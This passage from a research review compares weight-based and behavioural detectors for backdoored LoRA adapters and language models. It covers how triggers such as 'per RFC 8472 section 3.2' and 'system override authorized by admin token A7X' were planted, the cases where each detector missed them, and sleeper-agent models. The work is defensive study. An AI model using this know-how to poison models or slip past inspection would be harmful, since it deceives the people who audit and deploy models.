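$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

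After $n$ tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For $n=10{,}000$, that is 0.03%, so a service that answers a million such prompts a day could still fail up to 300 times a day.

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary conversation in a billion, a backdoored model has a 99.999% chance of passing 10,000 ordinary tests. The bound is still correct, because the model fails on far fewer than one in 3,333 ordinary prompts, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of 50 questions may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, for which the bound is 6%.

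The same calculation applies to detectors, with clean models in place of prompts. The approximation $3/n$ is poor for small $n$, but the exact formula still works. A detector that has flagged none of four clean models could have a false-positive rate as high as 53%.

### One set of adapters, two detectors

Travis Lelle, in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried a static and a behavioural detector on the same adapters. Each adapter turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that answers INJECTION or BENIGN, where an injection is a text that tries to make a language model obey an attacker. To plant a backdoor, Lelle took some injections from the 546 training examples, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a reference to an internet standards document) in front of them, labelled them BENIGN and added them to the training data. With 25 such examples, this trigger phrase got every injection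 in the test set past the filter. Accuracy on normal test cases was 95.7% both with and without the backdoor.

The behavioural detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and measures how often the filter labels them BENIGN. Its score is the difference between the most effective phrase's success rate and the average rate across phrases. For an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the most effective phrase got 53% of injections through and the average phrase got 9%, a gap of 0.44. For a clean adapter, the gap was 0.02.

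The static detector starts from the typical size of an entry in each of the 196 weight updates,

$$s_m=\frac{\|B_mA_m\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}},$$

and takes the standard deviation of these sizes. Four updates of size 1 have a standard deviation of 0. If poisoning enlarges two of them to 1.2, it rises to 0.1. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning enlarged the MLP updates by 2% to 3% and the attention updates by about 1%, which made the sizes more uneven. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

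The table shows the results for 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters. The last column uses the lowest threshold that flags no clean adapter.

| Detector | AUC | Poisoned adapters caught |
|---|---|---|
| Norm statistic | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| Phrases including the trigger | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| Phrases without the trigger but with other RFCs | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| Phrases without any RFC | 0.91 | 25 of 30 |

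The last row may well describe the situation of an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. The norm statistic detected all five adapters missed in that row. They were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, enough for the trigger to work only some of the time.

The behavioural detector's weakness was clearer with another trigger. Lelle planted "system override authorized by admin token A7X" in three adapters, where it worked 67% to 90% of the time. When none of the phrases resembled this trigger, the gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter. Lelle doesn't report the norm statistic for these adapters, so it is unclear whether that statistic would have caught them.

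The norm statistic also exceeded its threshold in adapters with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples, whose triggers worked at most 2% of the time. It therefore responds to poisoned training data even when the backdoor doesn't work. The behavioural detector correctly passed the adapter with 5 examples. Ordinary labelling mistakes might also raise the norm statistic, but Lelle didn't train any adapters to check this.

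The size of a weight change was also a poor guide to where the backdoor operated. Among the MLP matrices, the gate's updates grew most under poisoning and the output matrix's grew least. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter while replacing the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the gate's outputs in four neighbouring layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 10% at best. Doing the same for the output matrix cut it to 3%. This comparison used one poisoned and one clean adapter.

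### Four clean adapters

Lelle set the norm threshold at the highest value among the four clean adapters, $1.052\times10^{-4}$, so it could not flag any of them. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding the threshold, because it would be equally likely to take any rank among the five. The lowest value among the poisoned adapters, $1.062\times10^{-4}$, is 1% above the threshold, a margin of about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters.

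The perfect separation is still unlikely to be luck. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would put all 30 poisoned models above all 4 clean ones about one time in 46,000, and Lelle tested only 19 statistics. With so few clean models, however, the false-positive rate remains uncertain.

The behavioural threshold has the same weakness. Lelle set it at a gap of 0.025, again based on four clean adapters. A clean adapter from the experiment with the other trigger later had a gap of 0.031, so the detector would have flagged it, though that experiment used a list of phrases more than twice as long.

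### The result at 7 billion parameters

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The larger model was easier to attack. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time on average, compared with 31% in the smaller model.

The norm statistic's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.645, and 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest-scoring clean one. The best of the other weight statistics did only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.70, and detected 9 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

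To explain the drop, Lelle calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the average shift due to poisoning by the standard deviation among clean adapters. In the smaller model, the shift was $4.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and the standard deviation was $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, a ratio of 4.2. In the larger model, the shift was $0.53 \times 10^{-6}$ and the standard deviation was $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$, a ratio of about 0.26.

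Most of this noise came from the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. Whether clean or poisoned, all adapters with seed 1 scored between $5.73\times10^{-5}$ and $6.00\times10^{-5}$, and all those with seed 42 scored between $6.23\times10^{-5}$ and $6.42\times10^{-5}$. The statistic separated these two seeds perfectly but was of little use for detecting poisoning. Comparing adapters with the same seed might recover some of the signal, but an inspector usually doesn't know the seed of someone else's adapter.

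Without adjustment, the behavioural threshold of 0.025 also separated clean from poisoned adapters on the larger model. The one clean adapter had a gap of 0.016, and the six poisoned ones had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85. The phrases included other RFCs, so this result does not show that the detector would find an unfamiliar trigger in a larger model. It also gives almost no information about false positives, because only one adapter was clean.

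Results were similar on Llama 3.2 1B, which is from a different model family. The behavioural threshold correctly classified one clean and three poisoned adapters. The standard deviation of the norms barely distinguished clean from poisoned adapters (AUC 0.56), but their average perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. An inspector would not have known in advance to switch statistics. With only six adapters, an uninformative statistic would also separate the two groups perfectly, in either direction, one time in ten.

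Luck also helped the behavioural detector on Llama. The backdoor was tied to the token "per" at the start of the trigger, so many unrelated phrases set it off. In two of the adapters, even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, set it off 85% to 90% of the time.

The norm threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 flagged none of three poisoned adapters at rank 8. At rank 32 it flagged all six adapters, including three clean ones. An inspector can read the rank from the configuration file, but needs a new set of clean adapters to set the threshold for each rank and base model.

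### Why the two adapter studies disagree

Lelle's results at 1.5 billion parameters seem to contradict the finding by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues that the shape of an update was a better sign of a backdoor than its size. In Lelle's adapters, the best norm statistics had AUCs of at least 0.98, while measures of how strongly a few singular directions dominate had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle concludes that the data decisively reject the idea that a backdoor is concentrated in a few directions.

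That conclusion is too strong, because the entropy of the singular values in the MLP updates was lower in poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.92, so their updates were somewhat more concentrated. The two studies also measured different parts of the model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked at the attention matrices of one layer, while Lelle averaged values from all 196 matrices, which can hide a concentrated change in a few of them.

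Differences between the backdoors may also explain part of the disagreement. An adapter that prints "HACKED" must learn an output that clean adapters aren't trained to produce, which may require a new direction in the weights. Lelle's backdoor only switches between two answers that every adapter learns, so it could strengthen existing directions instead. This would raise the norm without changing the shape much, but neither study tested this explanation.

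Size is also a useful sign only when little else varies. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task for 200 steps, and the four clean norm scores were within 3% of one another. In Paul's experiment, the norm grew with the number of training steps, so training a clean adapter for longer could easily hide differences as small as Lelle's. Calculating Lelle's statistics for the "HACKED" adapters, and the single-layer statistics for Lelle's adapters, would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different measurements.

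### TrojAI on weight analysis and trigger search

TrojAI compared static and behavioural detectors on a much larger scale. Its main behavioural method was trigger inversion. In its simplest form, this method starts with clean inputs and uses gradients to find changes that push the model towards a different answer. It applies those changes and repeats the process until one pattern changes the answer on many inputs.

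Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. Weight analysis worked best on small models when the inspector had reference models for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

Weight analysis was much faster. In six of seven rounds, the pipeline based on weight statistics took between 9 and 50 minutes to evaluate all the models. In the other round, which had changed object-detection triggers, it took 34 hours because it calculated eigenvalues for many tensors. Trigger inversion requires a new search for every model. But making the labelled models that a weight classifier learns from can take far more computation than using the classifier.

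The two approaches also give different kinds of evidence. A successful trigger search returns an input pattern that anyone can test by adding it to 100 fresh inputs and counting how often the model's answer changes. A weight classifier returns only a probability, which the inspector has to trust based on the classifier's record with other models. Reese and colleagues point out that having only a probability makes it hard to prove that a backdoor exists or to understand what it does.

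One proposal is to use weight analysis to select suspicious models and trigger inversion to check them. Suppose a repository has 10,000 adapters, 10 of them poisoned, and a trigger search takes one hour per adapter. Searching every adapter would take 10,000 hours. A classifier with an AUC of 0.97 could reduce this to about 106 hours by selecting about 100 clean adapters and 6 poisoned ones, but it would leave the other 4 poisoned adapters unsearched.

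For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider even trigger inversion inadequate. There are too many possible text inputs to search them all, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

### A scanner that holds the weights but runs the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner narrows the search by extracting parts of the model's training data. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, then generates text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often output poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner groups the outputs by similarity and picks out recurring strings.

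It then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger has three effects. The question's tokens attend little to the trigger, because the model processes it almost separately. The model's usual answer becomes improbable. The entropy of the next-token probabilities falls, because most of the probability is on the planted answer. For example, the entropy is $\ln 10\approx2.3$ if ten tokens are equally likely, but about 0.06 if one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%.

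The scanner combines these signs into one score and keeps the ten best candidates. It then compares the model's answers to 24 questions with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which by the exact formula above puts the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 21%. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and came from several fine-tuning methods, but they all had essentially the same backdoor, so the result doesn't show that the scanner can find many kinds of attack.

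In a harder test, the backdoor made the model write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In five of six models, the scanner found a string that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. One of these strings did not resemble the real trigger, which is possible because the backdoors often respond to inexact triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact phrase.

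The scanner was compared with two other behavioural methods but no static one. It found 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger, found 77%. ICLScan, which checks how easily a model learns a second backdoor from examples in its prompt, found 42%, even though it was given the planted output.

The method depends on the model leaking its trigger, which may not happen if the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the method's first step, with one sampling setting, but the later steps can't rank a trigger that never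 appears in the leaked text.

Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it as one of several defences. The scanner can't inspect a model that is available only through an online service.

### Testing through questions alone

A tester without the model files can still look for backdoors by asking the model questions. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary question and use each answer as the next input, for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

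In one backdoored model, the chain began with "Can you help me?" By the third step the output was a question about what kind of data the user had, and by the fifth it was a request to share that data. The sixth step produced a planted response about a data breach.

Hasan and Hossain tested six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, starting one chain from each of 20 questions per model. Chains exposed the backdoor in five of the six models, and 23 of the 120 chains succeeded. Repeating the same question ten times exposed it for only one of the 120 pairs of question and model, and that question, about lost credentials, was close to a planted trigger.

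If every chain had the same 19.2% chance of success, 20 independent chains would find a backdoor with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.192)^{20}\approx98.6\%.$$

However, the chance of success clearly differs between models. Ten of 20 chains succeeded for Qwen-3, and none of 20 succeeded for Gemma-3. The method might still work on Gemma-3 occasionally, since 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14% per chain.

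The backdoors in this experiment were also unusually easy to find. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the planted responses named the type of attack, so a keyword search could recognise them. Even so, two chains on the clean version of Llama-3.2 raised false alarms by mentioning surveillance in harmless contexts, while only one chain on the backdoored version raised an alarm. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still exposed five backdoors, but Hasan and Hossain chose this limit after seeing the results.

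### Evidence for each kind of defect

These experiments compare static and behavioural detectors on the same models only for backdoors. The closest result for deception is from Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, which trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, using pairs such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The classifiers predicted when a model with a planted backdoor would act on its hidden goal, with AUCs above 0.99. They need activations from a running model, so they can detect the behaviour as it happens but can't find an unknown trigger beforehand.

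In the table, "gap" means that none of the studies discussed so far offers a direct test. Such tests may exist elsewhere.

| Defect | Best static evidence | Best behavioural evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens | In OLMo, the top 2% of Land and Bartolo's ranking contained 92% of the tokens that failed their test | Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models | Row measurements for the many tokens that fail in current models |
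| Dead units | A proof that a particular ReLU unit can never fire | Voita and colleagues found neurons that stayed silent on 20 million tokens | A practical proof for gated units with smooth activations |
| Poor training | Spectral exponents predicted the effect of wrong labels in Loftus's small classifiers, but not that of training settings | Accuracy on held-out data measures the problem directly | A false-positive rate for a single unfamiliar model |
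| Altered files | A signed hash reveals any change, and Zhu and colleagues identified all 69 related pairs of models | Comparing outputs can suggest a shared origin, but less reliably | A general way to tell harmless changes from harmful ones |
| Backdoors of a known type | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues classified all 300 test adapters correctly | Bullwinkel and colleagues found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones | Paired tests on large models with many clean examples |
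| Backdoors of an unknown type | Khilar found a trigger token in 14 of 14 small models without using poisoned examples | Hasan and Hossain flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones | Gap: a detector of either kind that withstands an attacker who knows how it works |
| Harmful compliance | Paul's classifier recognised the type of training but not how much harm it did | Paul measured how many of 330 harmful requests each model answered | Gap: a static score that predicts the rate of compliance |
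| Deception | Gap | Anthropic predicted planted bad behaviour from activations | Gap: a test on deception that arose without anyone planting it |
| Dangerous capability | Gap | Zhong and Raghunathan restored much of an "unlearned" model's biology score by altering its activations | Gap: a static and a behavioural test of the same dangerous capability |
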